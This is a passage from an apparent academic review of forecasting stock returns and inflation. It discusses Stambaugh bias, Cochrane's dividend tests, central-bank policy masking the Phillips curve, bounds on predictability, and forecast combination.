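The predictor's autocorrelation, φ, is the fraction of a deviation from the mean that remains a year later. In *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, Cochrane (2007) estimates φ at 0.941 for the log ratio of dividends to prices, so half of a deviation remains after 11.4 years. For a variable this persistent, the first twenty years of data contain on average only 31% of its long-run variance, which makes them about as informative as six years of independent observations. With a true annual R² of 4%, this persistence moves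 the break-even point from 24 years to about 46.

Slow-moving price ratios have a second problem, which Stambaugh analyzed in *Predictive Regressions*. Suppose that returns are unpredictable and that stocks do very well for a decade by luck. Prices rise faster than dividends, so the dividend yield is high at the start of the decade and low at the end. A researcher looking back finds that high yields came before high returns, but the early yields look high only because the data include the later, lower ones.

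Lewellen (2004), in *Predicting returns with financial ratios*, gives a simple derivation. Let the predictor follow

xₜ₊₁ = c + φ xₜ + μₜ₊₁

and let γ be the covariance of the return surprise ε with μ, divided by the variance of μ. For the dividend yield γ is negative, since a price rise raises returns and lowers the yield. The errors in the two estimated coefficients are then linked:

β̂ − β = γ (φ̂ − φ) + noise

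Sample autocorrelations are too low on average, by roughly (1 + 3φ)/T, because any series appears to return to its own sample mean. The bias in β̂ is γ times this downward bias, so β̂ is too high when γ is negative. In Cochrane's annual data for 1927 to 2004, γ is about −0.9, and the formula gives an upward bias of 0.044. Cochrane's simulations give 0.049, about half of the estimated slope of 0.097.

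The usual significance tests ignore this bias. In monthly data, they gave p-values of 6% for 1927–1996 and 2% for 1952–1996, but Stambaugh's corrected values, as Cochrane reports them, are 17% and 15%. In Lewellen's simulations of 300 months of returns, more than 85% of the estimated slopes were positive, even though the very persistent predictor had no effect on returns. The bias also makes forecasts worse, because the forecaster reacts too strongly to the dividend yield. If the bias is as large as the standard error, as it roughly is in Cochrane's data, the slope's expected squared error is twice what the standard error alone implies.

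### A stronger in-sample test

Lewellen found a way to recover some of the lost significance. By the formula above, luck produces a large slope mainly in samples where the estimated autocorrelation is far below the true one. The true autocorrelation cannot exceed 1, or prices would move ever further from dividends. For 1946–2000 the monthly estimate was 0.997, so it could be at most 0.003 too low, which limits how much of the slope the bias can explain. In these data, Stambaugh's correction reduced the ordinary slope estimate from 0.92 to 0.20, with a p-value of 31%, while Lewellen's reduced it only to 0.66, with a t-statistic of 4.67.

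Adding the data for 1995–2000, when low dividend yields came before very high returns, cut the ordinary slope in this test from 2.23 to 0.92. But it also raised the yield's estimated autocorrelation from 0.986 to 0.997, which lowered the largest possible bias from 1.25 to 0.25. The evidence for predictability therefore stayed strong even though the predictor had forecast very badly in those years. A forecaster can reasonably find this unsatisfying. If the normal level of the dividend yield had shifted, that alone would push the estimated autocorrelation towards 1. Lewellen answers that if a permanent fall in the premium caused the shift, then the yield did track expected returns.

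Other methods that allow for persistence have given weaker results. *Robust Econometric Inference for Stock Return Predictability* tests several financial variables on US data for 1927–2012 and finds some predictability at short horizons over the whole period, but almost none after 1952. The evidence weakens at longer horizons.

### Dividends that did not grow

Cochrane argued that the best evidence for predictable returns comes from dividends, because high prices relative to dividends must lead to low returns if they neither last nor lead to faster dividend growth. Let βᵣ be the slope when the log dividend yield predicts returns, and β_d the slope when it predicts dividend growth. The definition of a return then implies, to a close approximation,

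βᵣ − β_d = 1 − 0.96 φ

where 0.96 comes from the average ratio of prices to dividends. With φ = 0.941 the right-hand side is about 0.09, so the two slopes cannot both be zero. If returns are unpredictable, β_d has to be about −0.09, which means that low prices must come before slow dividend growth.

In the data, βᵣ is 0.097 and β_d is 0.008, which is almost zero and has the wrong sign. Cochrane simulated 50,000 histories in which returns were unpredictable and dividend growth was predictable. A return slope as large as the real one appeared in 22% of them, in line with Stambaugh's correction, but a dividend slope as high as the real one appeared in only 1.6%. The dividend test is stronger partly because surprises in dividends are almost unrelated to surprises in the dividend yield, so β_d has hardly any bias.

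The result depends on φ. If deviations in the dividend yield have a half-life of 69 years instead of 11, the figure rises from 1.6% to 6.3%. Cochrane considers 69 years the longest sensible half-life. For returns in excess of the bill rate, which are closer to the equity premium, the corresponding figures are 1.1% and 3.6%.

The way dividends are measured may also matter. The standard data assume that investors reinvest the year's earlier dividends in stocks until December, which adds some of the year's stock return to measured dividend growth and could hide a real relation. Erik Hjalmarsson and Tamás Kiss have also disputed that dividend growth adds anything to tests based on the full likelihood of the data, and Cochrane replied to them in *The Dog and the Straw Man* (2021). On balance, the dividend evidence makes it hard to believe that expected returns are constant, but it doesn't give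 a forecaster a more accurate slope because, as Cochrane points out, the point estimate is the same whichever test one uses.

### Simulated contests with a true predictor

Cochrane then reversed the experiment by simulating a new set of artificial histories in which dividend growth was unpredictable and every movement in the dividend yield came from a change in expected returns. These assumptions favor the dividend yield about as much as a simulation can while staying close to the data. Cochrane repeated Welch and Goyal's annual contest in each history, with forecasts starting in year 20.

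The historical average still won in about 80% of the simulated histories. With φ = 0.94 and a true slope of about 0.1, the dividend yield did worse in 32% of them than it did in the real data. With φ = 0.99 and a slope of about 0.05, the figure was 39%. The dividend yield's loss in the real data is therefore no evidence that returns are unpredictable. A useless predictor would usually lose as well, so for this variable the contest can hardly be used to distinguish a true predictor from a useless one.

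According to the simple break-even formula, the dividend yield should have won on average, with an R² of about 4% and forecasts from year 20 onwards. The yield's slow movement and Stambaugh's bias can plausibly explain why it did worse, since both make the slope harder to estimate in a short record. Campbell and Thompson's simulation supports a related point about true predictors.

### Which kind of test detects more

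Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, asked which of these two kinds of test is better at showing that a relation exists. A test can find a relation that isn't there or miss one that is. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real relation.

Many researchers trust out-of-sample tests because they expect fewer false discoveries than from in-sample tests. Inoue and Kilian showed that in large samples, with correct critical values, the two kinds of test give false discoveries equally often. An in-sample F-test already allows for the number of predictors in the regression. Both kinds give too many false discoveries if a researcher tries many predictors and reports only the best, because a researcher can see an out-of-sample result and then try another variable. Critical values that allow for this search can correct both.

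The choice then depends on power, and the in-sample tests usually had more of it. Inoue and Kilian simulated a predictor with an autocorrelation of 0.9 and used between 30% and 70% of the data for the first estimates. The in-sample tests detected the relation more often than any of four out-of-sample tests, for every strength of the relation and every split of the data. The advantage was greater when theory gave the sign of β, since an in-sample t-test can use that information. With two candidate predictors and critical values that allowed for the search, the t-test still had more power than the out-of-sample tests, but the ranking of the F-test and the out-of-sample tests varied from case to case.

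An out-of-sample test isn't necessarily better when the relation between a predictor and its target changes over time. If a predictor works for only part of the record, an in-sample F-test will still detect it once the sample is large enough, while an out-of-sample test can miss it. One exception is a slope that changes sign exactly halfway through the data, so that the two halves cancel. But someone choosing a forecast today wants to know whether the relation still holds, and an in-sample test can give a clear positive result for one that ended decades ago. Inoue and Kilian themselves distinguish testing whether a relation exists from choosing the model that forecasts better. Their results also assume large samples and exclude some very persistent predictors, so they apply only loosely to seventy years of dividend yields.

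### A simulated Phillips curve

For inflation, Clark and McCracken (2003), in *The Predictive Content of the Output Gap for Inflation*, measured how far low statistical power could explain the Phillips curve's poor forecasting record. They used revised US data for 1957 to 2001, two price indexes and two estimates of the output gap. The gap was highly significant in-sample in every version, but its out-of-sample performance was less consistent. With the GDP price index and the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the gap, four-quarter forecasts had an RMSE 10% below that of an autoregression in 1977–1984 and 16% below it in 1985–1992, but 7% above it in 1993–2001. The autoregression was the main benchmark, and results with a random walk were very similar.

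They then simulated economies in which the gap had a constant effect on inflation, equal to their estimate. For each economy they ran a bootstrap, a further set of simulations in which the gap had no effect, to find out how large a gain could arise by chance. The in-sample test detected the effect at least 97% of the time. For one-quarter forecasts of the GDP price index, a test that compared MSEs detected it 91% of the time over 1977–2001 and 67% of the time over 1977–1984. For four-quarter forecasts of core consumer prices over 1977–1984, that test detected it only 55% of the time.

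Even a true and stable Phillips curve would therefore have an uneven record. Over 1977–2001, the typical simulated gain in four-quarter forecasts of core consumer prices was 8%, but the middle 90% of results ranged from a gain of 21% to a loss of 3%. Over the shorter periods, the Phillips curve could lose to the autoregression up to 30% of the time.

Low power did not explain the timing of the failures, however. In the simulations, later forecasts used more data to estimate the coefficients, so power tended to rise slightly over time. But in several comparisons using real data, the gap stopped being useful in the 1990s. Some of the actual losses were also well outside the simulated range. The simulations came closer to the real record when the effect of the gap changed at certain dates, but not when the other coefficients or the size of the shocks changed. Direct tests found little evidence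 that the gap's effect had changed, but these tests often miss such changes.

In their working paper, Clark and McCracken attributed most of the weak out-of-sample evidence to instability, but in the published article (2006) they attributed "a significant portion" of it to low power and added that instability also played a role. Both versions support a mixture of the two causes, and with so few separate episodes in the data, the exact shares are probably impossible to determine.

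### Welch and Goyal's reply

Welch and Goyal use the out-of-sample test to check whether a regression that fits in-sample is also stable. They reply to their critics that any such check will sometimes reject a good model. Simulations that assume a stable model therefore capture these mistaken rejections but not the benefit of the check, which is detecting unstable models.

Welch and Goyal also argue that critics should measure the power of out-of-sample tests only in simulated histories with a significant in-sample fit, because the others are irrelevant. They simulated stable models, with slopes equal to those estimated on the full record, and calculated how often the out-of-sample gain was significant. For the book-to-market ratio, the gain was significant in 42% of all histories but in 67% of those with a significant in-sample fit. The table gives the figures for all four single predictors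 that had a significant in-sample fit in the annual data.

| Predictor | Power in all simulated histories | Power where the in-sample fit was significant | Significant gain in the real data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book-to-market ratio | 42% | 67% | No |
| Investment-capital ratio | 47% | 77% | No |
| Net share issuance | 57% | 78% | No |
| Shares as a fraction of all new securities | 72% | 85% | Yes |

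This part of the reply is persuasive, but at 67% power a true predictor would still fail one time in three. The four results together are stronger evidence than any one of them. If all four predictors were true and stable and their tests were independent, the chance that at most one would pass would be about 4%. All four tests use the same stock returns, so they aren't independent and the real chance is higher. Slopes that researchers selected for their significance also tend to be exaggerated, and if these slopes are, the power figures are too high.

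Welch and Goyal also say that the book-to-market model did worse in the real data, where it lost to the average by 0.01 percentage points of RMSE, than in any simulated history. This claim deserves little weight because it is hard to reconcile with their statement that the model beat the average in 78% of the simulations. For both to be true, the other 22% would all have to be ties or losses smaller than 0.01 percentage points.

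Welch and Goyal's argument about timing is better. The error added by estimating a slope, σ²/T, shrinks as data accumulate, yet most of the predictors did well early and badly late. They point out that a test with more weight on the later forecasts, when the slopes are more precise, would have more power and make the models look even worse. Cochrane's simulations don't explain this timing, because they compare only the total result over the whole test.

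Price ratios are a partial exception. An error in the estimated slope adds an amount to the expected squared forecast error that grows with (x − x̄)², the squared distance of the predictor from its past average. After 100 years of data, this amount is about 1% of σ² for a typical value of the predictor, but about 9% for a value three standard deviations from the average. Dividend yields were at record lows in the late 1990s, so even a small error in the slope could have produced large forecast errors then. This explanation works less well for the other variables, because Welch and Goyal found that the poor results for most of them were not confined to the late 1990s.

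Low power can therefore explain why the dividend yield lost to the average, but it is a weak explanation for why so many predictors failed after 1975. The historical average can be the better forecast even if expected returns vary a great deal. Cochrane accepts this and writes of the two positions that "both views are right, if correctly interpreted". He cites work by Shmuel Kandel and Robert Stambaugh and by Nicholas Barberis on investors who allow for their uncertainty about the slope. Such investors should use a much smaller slope than they estimate, which brings their forecasts most of the way back to the average.

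## Economic theory: what central banks and investors leave to be forecast

More data reduces estimation error, but a predictor can also fail no matter how much data there is, because people act on it. Central banks use inflation forecasts to decide how to change inflation, and investors trade on return forecasts.

### A central bank that acts on its forecasts

Let π* be the central bank's inflation target and gₜ the unemployment gap, uₜ − u*. Suppose that if the bank did nothing, inflation next year would differ from the target by a foreseeable amount zₜ and a surprise eₜ₊₁:

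zₜ = −b gₜ + sₜ

Here b is the true effect of unemployment, and sₜ covers everything else that the bank can see coming, such as a rise in import prices that shops have not yet passed on. The bank moves its interest rate so as to offset a fraction d of zₜ. Inflation is then

πₜ₊₁ = π* − (1 − d) b gₜ + (1 − d) sₜ + eₜ₊₁

If g and s are unrelated, a forecaster who regresses inflation on unemployment finds a slope of −(1 − d)b, not −b. The table assumes that b is 0.6 and that z and e have equal variances.

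| Share of the foreseeable deviation offset, d | Slope on unemployment | Share of inflation's variance that is forecastable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −0.30 | 20% |
| 0.8 | −0.12 | 4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

In every row, a one-point fall in unemployment would raise inflation by 0.6 points if the bank left its interest rate alone. By adjusting the rate, the bank hides this effect, much as a good thermostat hides the effect of the weather by keeping a room at 20 degrees even when it is freezing outside. Even if the bank offsets only 80% of what it foresees, a forecaster with one predictor needs about 25 years of data to do better than a constant, and Atkeson and Ohanian's test covered 16.

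Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro, in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (2019), consider a bank that dislikes unemployment gaps as well as inflation gaps. Rewritten with unemployment in place of their output gap, the bank minimizes (π − π*)² + λg², where λ is the weight on unemployment and the Phillips curve is π − π* = −b g + s. The solution is

π − π* = (λ / b) g

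The plot of inflation against unemployment slopes upward, although the true Phillips curve slopes downward. The central bank cancels shifts in demand, which would have moved the economy along the curve, leaving only supply shocks. When a supply shock raises inflation, the bank accepts some extra unemployment to bring inflation partly back down, so the two rise together.

The argument implies that a Phillips curve should be easier to see where the central bank cannot react. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it cannot cool a boom in a single city. McLeay and Tenreyro compared American metropolitan areas and found a steeper curve once they removed what all areas had in common. The European Central Bank also cannot offset low unemployment in a single member country, but Croonenbroeck and Stadtmann found that the random walk beat national Phillips curves in almost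 all of the fifteen countries they studied. The regional effect may be real but too small to improve a forecast.

### Forecasts from a large model

In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) tested the policy argument on a model that contains a central bank. A DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) model derives the behavior of households, firms and the central bank from assumptions about their aims and constraints. They used Frank Smets and Raf Wouters's version, which fits seven data series with 36 estimated parameters. They re-estimated it for each forecast date from 1992 to 2004, using the data available at the time, and compared its forecasts with those of a statistical model and the Federal Reserve staff.

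The DSGE model had smaller errors than both rivals except for inflation at very short horizons. But when Edge and Gürkaynak regressed actual inflation on each forecast, they found that the forecasts explained little of the variation in inflation beyond the current quarter. For the current quarter, the staff's forecast explained 48% of the variation and the DSGE model's 13%. For the next quarter, the figures were 8% and zero. A constant forecast equal to average inflation over the period did about as well as any of these forecasts and often better, though nobody knew that average in advance.

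Edge and Gürkaynak argue that this is no evidence against the model, because the model implies that inflation is hard to predict when the central bank responds strongly to it. They admit that a "wrong" model, in which inflation is a constant plus noise, also implies that inflation is hard to predict. They did not calculate how much predictability their model allows. Because wages in the model are sticky, the bank cannot fully stabilize prices, wages and output at the same time, so even the best policy would leave some inflation forecastable.

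In a published comment, Ricardo Reis objected that inflation fell sharply after 2008 and that the model's errors in 2008–2010 were large and persistent. If policy had made inflation unpredictable, such a run of errors should have been very unlikely, unless policy had suddenly become ineffective. It may have, because the Federal Reserve cut its rate almost to zero in December 2008 and could not cut much further. But the model did not include this limit, so this explanation cannot be used to defend it.

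### Lost predictability in a calmer economy

Output and inflation became much steadier in the mid-1980s, a change economists call the Great Moderation. *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability* (D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico, 2009) measures how forecast accuracy changed, using 131 monthly American series and rolling ten-year windows. The model that forecast best before 1985 was an autoregression with a few added factors that summarized all the series. The benchmark was a random walk in twelve-month inflation, with a drift estimated from the last ten years. The table gives the factor model's MSE for consumer price inflation divided by the benchmark's.

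| Months ahead | 1971–1984 | 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 1.32 |

The factor model's MSE twelve months ahead fell by half, from about 4.1 to 2.1, but the random walk's fell further, from 9.4 to 1.6. An earlier version of the paper under the same title, by Giannone, D'Agostino and Surico, links the lost predictability of inflation to measures of real activity, especially housing.

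The pattern across horizons fits the policy argument, because interest rates take time to work and a central bank can do little about next month's inflation. The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts also lost their advantage over the random walk beyond the current quarter, as one would expect if policymakers act on those forecasts. Edge and Gürkaynak's results fit less well, because predictability in their data had nearly vanished by the next quarter, sooner than a change in interest rates could have removed it. Policy can explain this only if firms already set their prices expecting the bank to keep inflation steady.

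The main competing explanation is that the shocks became smaller. If all shocks shrank equally, that would explain why all forecasts improved, but not why predictors lost their advantage. In the small model above, halving the standard deviation of every shock leaves the forecastable share of the variance unchanged. For predictors to lose their advantage, the foreseeable shocks must shrink by more than the surprises. This could have happened if, for example, there were fewer big oil shocks, which take months to reach other prices. Its effect on inflation data would be identical to that of a larger d.

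D'Agostino and colleagues used simulations to try to separate the two explanations, better policy and smaller shocks. They fitted equations to each period, then combined the coefficients from one period with the shock variances from the other. For consumer prices, the relative MSE was 0.42 when both came from the early period and 1.03 when both came from the late one. Early coefficients with late shocks gave 0.49, and late coefficients with early shocks gave 0.90, so changed coefficients account for most of the loss of predictability. For producer prices, late coefficients alone made almost no difference. Because the coefficients reflect how firms set prices as well as how the central bank behaves, the consumer-price result is stronger evidence against the smaller-shocks explanation than for better policy.

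*Evolving U.S. Monetary Policy and the Decline of Inflation Predictability* (Benati and Surico, 2008) estimates a statistical model of interest rates, inflation, output and money whose coefficients drift over time. In the model, the predictable share of inflation's movements around its trend fell from 0.7–0.9 before October 1979, when Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve began its campaign against inflation, to 0.3–0.5 afterwards. The response of interest rates to inflation increased.

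A correlation between two such series could easily be a coincidence, so Benati and Surico also fitted a three-equation model of the economy to data for 1983–2005. The estimated policy rule raised interest rates by 1.9 points in the long run for each extra point of inflation. Under that rule, the model's predictable share was 0.55. When they weakened only the response to inflation, the share rose to about 0.68, and when they also weakened the response to output, it rose towards 0.75. The actual fall was about 0.4, measured between the midpoints of the two ranges, so policy accounts for a third to a half of it.

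Benati and Surico regard these fractions as lower bounds. Their model holds fixed firms' tendency to raise prices in line with past inflation, but other work by Benati suggests that this tendency weakens when a central bank becomes tougher. Still, their measure comes from fitted models rather than a comparison of forecasts, and it leaves out movements in the trend.

If policy explains why predictors of inflation fail, they should start working again when a central bank stops reacting. The Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero until March 2022, when inflation was already above 7%, so 2021 was a good test of this prediction. Phillips curve forecasts based on unemployment mostly missed the rise in inflation, although those based on the ratio of vacancies to unemployment did somewhat better. This is evidence against the policy explanation, but it isn't decisive because many of that year's shocks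 were new as well as large.

### Why a random walk and not the target?

Successful targeting explains why unemployment stopped helping, but it doesn't explain why the random walk won. If the bank offsets everything it foresees, inflation is π* + eₜ₊₁, and the errors of the two simple forecasts are

constant at the target: eₜ₊₁

random walk: eₜ₊₁ − eₜ

With independent surprises of variance σ², the constant has an MSE of σ² and the random walk one of 2σ². The random walk's RMSE should be 41% higher, because it treats last year's surprise as permanent. In Edge and Gürkaynak's test the random walk did have very large errors, and the DSGE model usually beat it. (Their version used the latest single quarter, which is noisier than the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast's four.)

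The random walk can beat a constant forecast only if forecasters do not know the target or the target moves. A constant forecast that misses the target by m points has an MSE of σ² + m², compared with 2σ² for the random walk, so it is more accurate only if m is smaller than σ. The Atkeson-Ohanian forecast had an RMSE of 0.75 points in 1993–2000, which would make σ about 0.53. A forecaster therefore had to guess the Federal Reserve's target to within about half a point, and the Fed did not announce one until 2012. The average of past inflation was a poor guide to the target because American inflation had drifted down from about 4% in the mid-1980s.

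The random walk thus forecasts inflation well only if the central bank offsets most short-lived deviations from a goal that it has not announced and may be changing. This is consistent with Stock and Watson's estimates, in which shocks to trend inflation are small but not zero. Once a target is public and credible, the theory favors using it as the forecast, as in Marie Diron and Benoît Mojon's paper, *Forecasting the central bank's inflation objective is a good rule of thumb*.

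### Prices that already contain the forecast

Paul Samuelson made the classic argument about stocks in 1965: if buyers could be certain that a price would rise, it would already have risen (quoted in Hu, 2017, *The Predictability of Asset Returns*). Suppose that investors expect a share to be worth $110 in a year and require a return of 5%. They pay 110 / 1.05, or $104.76. Then they learn from a predictor that the share will probably be worth $115. At the old price the expected return is 9.8%, so investors buy until the price reaches $109.52 and the expected return is 5% again. The good news raises the price immediately and leaves no extra return to forecast.

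If the required premium never changes, this argument directly implies the historical-average forecast of stock returns, whereas the policy argument did not imply the random-walk forecast of inflation.

Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, add that forecasters are part of the process they study. They keep searching for patterns, and a stable pattern disappears once many investors have found it, so past data are a poor guide to which predictors will work next. Timmermann gives an example in UC San Diego's *Getting an Edge in today's Financial Markets is Possible*. Some firms used helicopters to check the level of oil in strategic reserves, and their advantage lasted until others copied them.

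Returns can still be predictable. Suppose that in a recession investors require 8% to hold the share expected to be worth $110, so its price falls to $101.85. Low prices then come before high returns. A regression on the dividend-price ratio can detect this pattern, but investors have no reason to trade it away, because the extra 3% pays them for bearing risk when they least want to. As Huang (2013) notes in *What Is the Maximum Return Predictability Permitted by Asset Pricing Models?*, predictable returns need not conflict with market efficiency.

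A risk premium should be high in bad times, should almost never be negative, and should persist after researchers publish evidence of it, whereas a mispricing can have either sign and should disappear as traders learn of it. A reliable forecast that stocks would do worse than bills would therefore be strong evidence against the risk explanation. The dividend-price regression began forecasting in 1992 that stocks would do worse than bills, but those forecasts were wrong.

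### How much predictability can risk explain?

Stephen Ross derived a ceiling on R² in 2005. Let m be the value that investors place on an extra dollar in each possible future, scaled to average one. It is high in bad times. In a market without free profits, the expected premium given a predictor z is

E(r | z) = −cov(m, r | z)

A covariance cannot be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so the expected premium is at most σ(m) σ(r) in either direction. The predictive R² is the variance of the expected premium divided by the variance of r, and so, if volatility is steady, it cannot exceed σ²(m). For an investor who holds the whole market, σ(m) is roughly γ times the market's standard deviation, where γ measures aversion to risk. This gives

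R² ≤ γ² σ²(market)

In *Upper Bounds on Return Predictability*, Huang and Zhou (2017) assume a monthly standard deviation of 4.5%, which gives a monthly ceiling of 20% if risk aversion (γ) is 10, 5.1% if it is 5 and 1.8% if it is 3. Studies they cite put average risk aversion near 3, while Ross thought 5 was high enough for a maximum. The ceiling depends on the most risk-averse investor, so survey averages are only a rough guide.

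Most predictors have R²s far below all of these limits. Skewness dispersion, with a monthly R² of 4.09%, would require a γ of at least 4.5. That is possible but high, and Babiak and colleagues attribute the result to early access to news, not risk. The ceiling is nearly useless at longer horizons. For annual returns with a standard deviation of 17.79%, it is already 28% when γ is 3.

Zhou (2010), in *How much stock return predictability can we expect from an asset pricing model?*, lowered the ceiling by asking which risks a particular theory allows investors to care about. The new limit is

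R² ≤ ρ² γ² σ²(market)

where ρ² measures how closely the theory's risk factors, such as consumption growth, move with the least variable m that fits observed asset prices. If ρ² is 0.1, a ceiling of 20% becomes 2%. Huang and Zhou tightened it further by using information about the predictor. In Huang's working paper, the dividend-price ratio had a monthly R² of 0.27%, against a ceiling of 0.03% for a well-known model in which risk aversion rises when consumption falls towards its habitual level.

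Huang and Zhou conclude that such theories leave out the risks that matter. But part of the excess may be luck, because even a predictor with no forecasting power has an expected in-sample R² of 0.1% to 0.2% in fifty to eighty years of monthly data. The dividend-price ratio has also forecast poorly out of sample, which is another reason to suspect luck.

Some recent estimates of predictability are hard to reconcile with this ceiling. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2026) estimates how much performance a large model loses because many coefficients are hard to learn, and adds this back. It puts the true monthly R² for the equity premium at no less than 6% with one type of model and 20% with another, although the best forecasts achieved only 2–3%. By Ross's formula, these figures require a γ of at least 5.4 and 9.9, respectively. Either some investors are much more averse to risk than surveys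 suggest, or investors are leaving large gains untaken, or the correction is too large. The last possibility is hard to dismiss because the two lower bounds are so far apart.

### Does predictability fade after publication?

The best-known evidence concerns individual stocks. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016) followed 97 variables that researchers had used to pick stocks that would outperform. The profits from these variables were 26% lower between the end of the original sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Chance findings can explain at most the 26% drop, since traders had not yet read the papers. McLean and Pontiff attribute the rest of the decline to investors trading on the published findings, and the returns held up better among stocks that are costly to trade.

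This has little bearing on the equity premium. A trader who buys one group of stocks and shorts another cancels most of their exposure to market movements, but a trader who bets on the whole market has to bear that risk. Competition should therefore remove market-wide predictability more slowly than predictable differences between stocks.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that investors traded the predictability away once it was published. Most of the classic predictors did poorly in the three decades after 1975, but Campbell and Shiller did not publish their influential results on price ratios until 1988. Forecasts based on the investment-capital ratio even improved after publication. Traders may have exploited some of these relations before academics described them, but for the market as a whole, chance findings and estimation error explain the failures at least as well.

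## Restricted and averaged forecasts, and what they are worth to an investor

If estimation error explains much of the poor record of stock-return predictors, forecasters should do better by relying less on estimated coefficients. They can use theory to restrict a regression, average the forecasts from many small regressions, or calculate the equity premium from option prices. The gains in accuracy over the historical average are small, usually well under 1% of the variance of monthly returns, so economists also ask what those gains would have been worth to an investor.

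### Restrictions from theory

A regression on a few decades of data can produce a slope with the wrong sign. In the early 1930s share prices were very low relative to earnings, which should point to high returns, but the slope estimated from earlier data was negative. The regression therefore forecast that stocks would do worse than bills. Campbell and Thompson argue that no sensible investor would have used such a forecast, and they add two rules. If the slope has the wrong sign, the forecaster sets it to zero and uses the historical average. If the forecast premium over bills is negative, the forecaster replaces it with zero, because risk-averse investors would not hold stocks they expected to earn less than bills.

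Campbell and Thompson tested the rules on S&P 500 returns up to 2005. They used at least twenty years of data before the first forecast and scored only forecasts from 1927 onward. The table gives the out-of-sample R² of some of their regressions.

| Predictor | Monthly, no rules | Monthly, both rules | Annual, no rules | Annual, both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | −0.65% | 0.08% | 5.53% | 5.63% |
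| Ten-year average earnings / price | 0.33% | 0.43% | 7.89% | 7.85% |
| Book-to-market ratio | −0.43% | 0.00% | −3.38% | 1.39% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.52% | 0.55% | 5.54% | 7.47% |
| Long-term bond yield | −0.19% | 0.20% | −0.15% | 2.26% |
| Corporate minus Treasury bond yield | −0.19% | −0.19% | −3.81% | −3.81% |
| Net share issuance | 0.34% | 0.50% | −4.27% | −2.38% |
| Consumption, wealth and income | −1.36% | 0.27% | −7.75% | −1.48% |

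The rules almost never hurt, and they turn several losses into small gains. But some of the annual regressions did well without them, and other choices in the test can evidently matter more. Without the rules, the dividend-price ratio had an annual R² of 5.53% in Campbell and Thompson's test, compared with −2.06% in Welch and Goyal's. Campbell and Thompson predicted ordinary returns instead of log returns, started a new annual forecast every month, began scoring later, and did not subtract a penalty for the extra coefficient.

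The rules also contain some hindsight, because the "right" signs agree with those estimated on the full sample. And the ban on negative forecasts may help mainly because extreme forecasts in either direction tend to be noise, which has little to do with theory. In *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios*, Hongye Guo and Jessica Wachter applied the ban to the 46 predictors that Goyal, Welch and Zafirov had collected, with data up to 2024. The median monthly R² rose from −0.25% to −0.06%. A cap at twice the historical average, which no theory requires, raised the median almost as much, to −0.09%.

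### A valuation formula instead of a regression

Campbell and Thompson's strictest version estimates no slope at all. If dividends grow at a constant rate and the ratio of dividends to prices stays the same, the return on stocks equals the dividend yield plus the growth rate. Companies grow by reinvesting the earnings that they don't pay out, so

expected return = D/P + (1 − D/E) × ROE

where D/P is the dividend-price ratio, D/E is the share of earnings paid out and ROE is the return that companies earn on their book value, after inflation. With a dividend yield of 2%, half of earnings paid out and an ROE of 8%, the expected real return is 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6%. Subtracting an average real interest rate of, say, 2% leaves an equity premium of 4%. Campbell and Thompson took the dividend yield from current prices and the other figures from past averages.

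Campbell and Thompson tried eleven forecasts of this type, based on dividends, earnings or book value. As ordinary regressions, these had monthly R²s between −0.66% and 0.32%. With the coefficients fixed by the formula, all eleven beat the historical average, with R²s between 0.24% and 0.97%. Theory explains only part of this improvement. The most accurate forecast set the premium equal to the ratio of ten-year average earnings to price, although that ratio estimates the whole real return on stocks, not the return above bills. When they adjusted it for growth and subtracted the real interest rate, its R² fell from 0.97% to 0.52%. They conclude that even a false restriction can help if it removes more variance than it adds bias.

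The gains also shrank over time. The fixed-coefficient forecasts had monthly R²s of 0.41% to 1.33% from 1927 to 1956, but only −0.54% to 0.16% from 1980 to 2005. The relation may have weakened, but Campbell and Thompson showed in a 2005 draft, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, that even a variable with a real and constant effect on returns is quite likely to forecast poorly for an extended period. If the true monthly R² is 0.5%, a forecaster who knows the exact slope still does worse than one who knows only the true average in about 35% of ten-year periods, and the chance of at least one such decade in six is above 90%.

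### Averaging many forecasts

Suppose that one model forecasts a premium of 2%, another forecasts 8%, and stocks then beat bills by 6%. The squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. The average forecast is 5%, and its squared error is only 1. The difference of 9 is the square of the three points between each forecast and their average. The same relation holds for any set of forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

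The averaged forecast is never worse than the typical forecast in the set, and its advantage grows as the forecasts disagree more. It may still fail to beat the historical average.

Suppose that ten unrelated predictors each explain 0.05% of the variance of monthly returns, or 0.5% together, and that the forecaster has fifty years of data. Each slope estimated from these 600 months adds about 1/600 of the variance, or 0.17%, to the squared error. Averaging the ten one-predictor forecasts shrinks each slope to a tenth of its estimated size, so its estimation error adds only a hundredth as much, and all ten together add 0.02%. The average also uses only a tenth of each predictor's true effect, but the first tenth reduces the squared error more than any later tenth. With 90% of the effect unused, 0.9² = 81% of the squared error that the predictors could remove remains, so the average removes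 19% of it.

| Forecast | Gain if slopes were known | Cost of estimating slopes | Expected out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One predictor | 0.05% | 0.17% | −0.12% |
| One regression on all ten | 0.50% | 1.67% | −1.17% |
| Average of ten one-predictor forecasts | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.08% |

Averaging gives up most of the available information and still produces the only forecast of the three that beats the historical average.

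David Rapach, Jack Strauss and Guofu Zhou recommended averaging the forecasts from individual regressions in *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction*. They argued that individual regressions fail because nobody knows the right model and because the relations between the predictors and returns change. Their averaged forecasts beat the historical average consistently over time, by a statistically significant margin.

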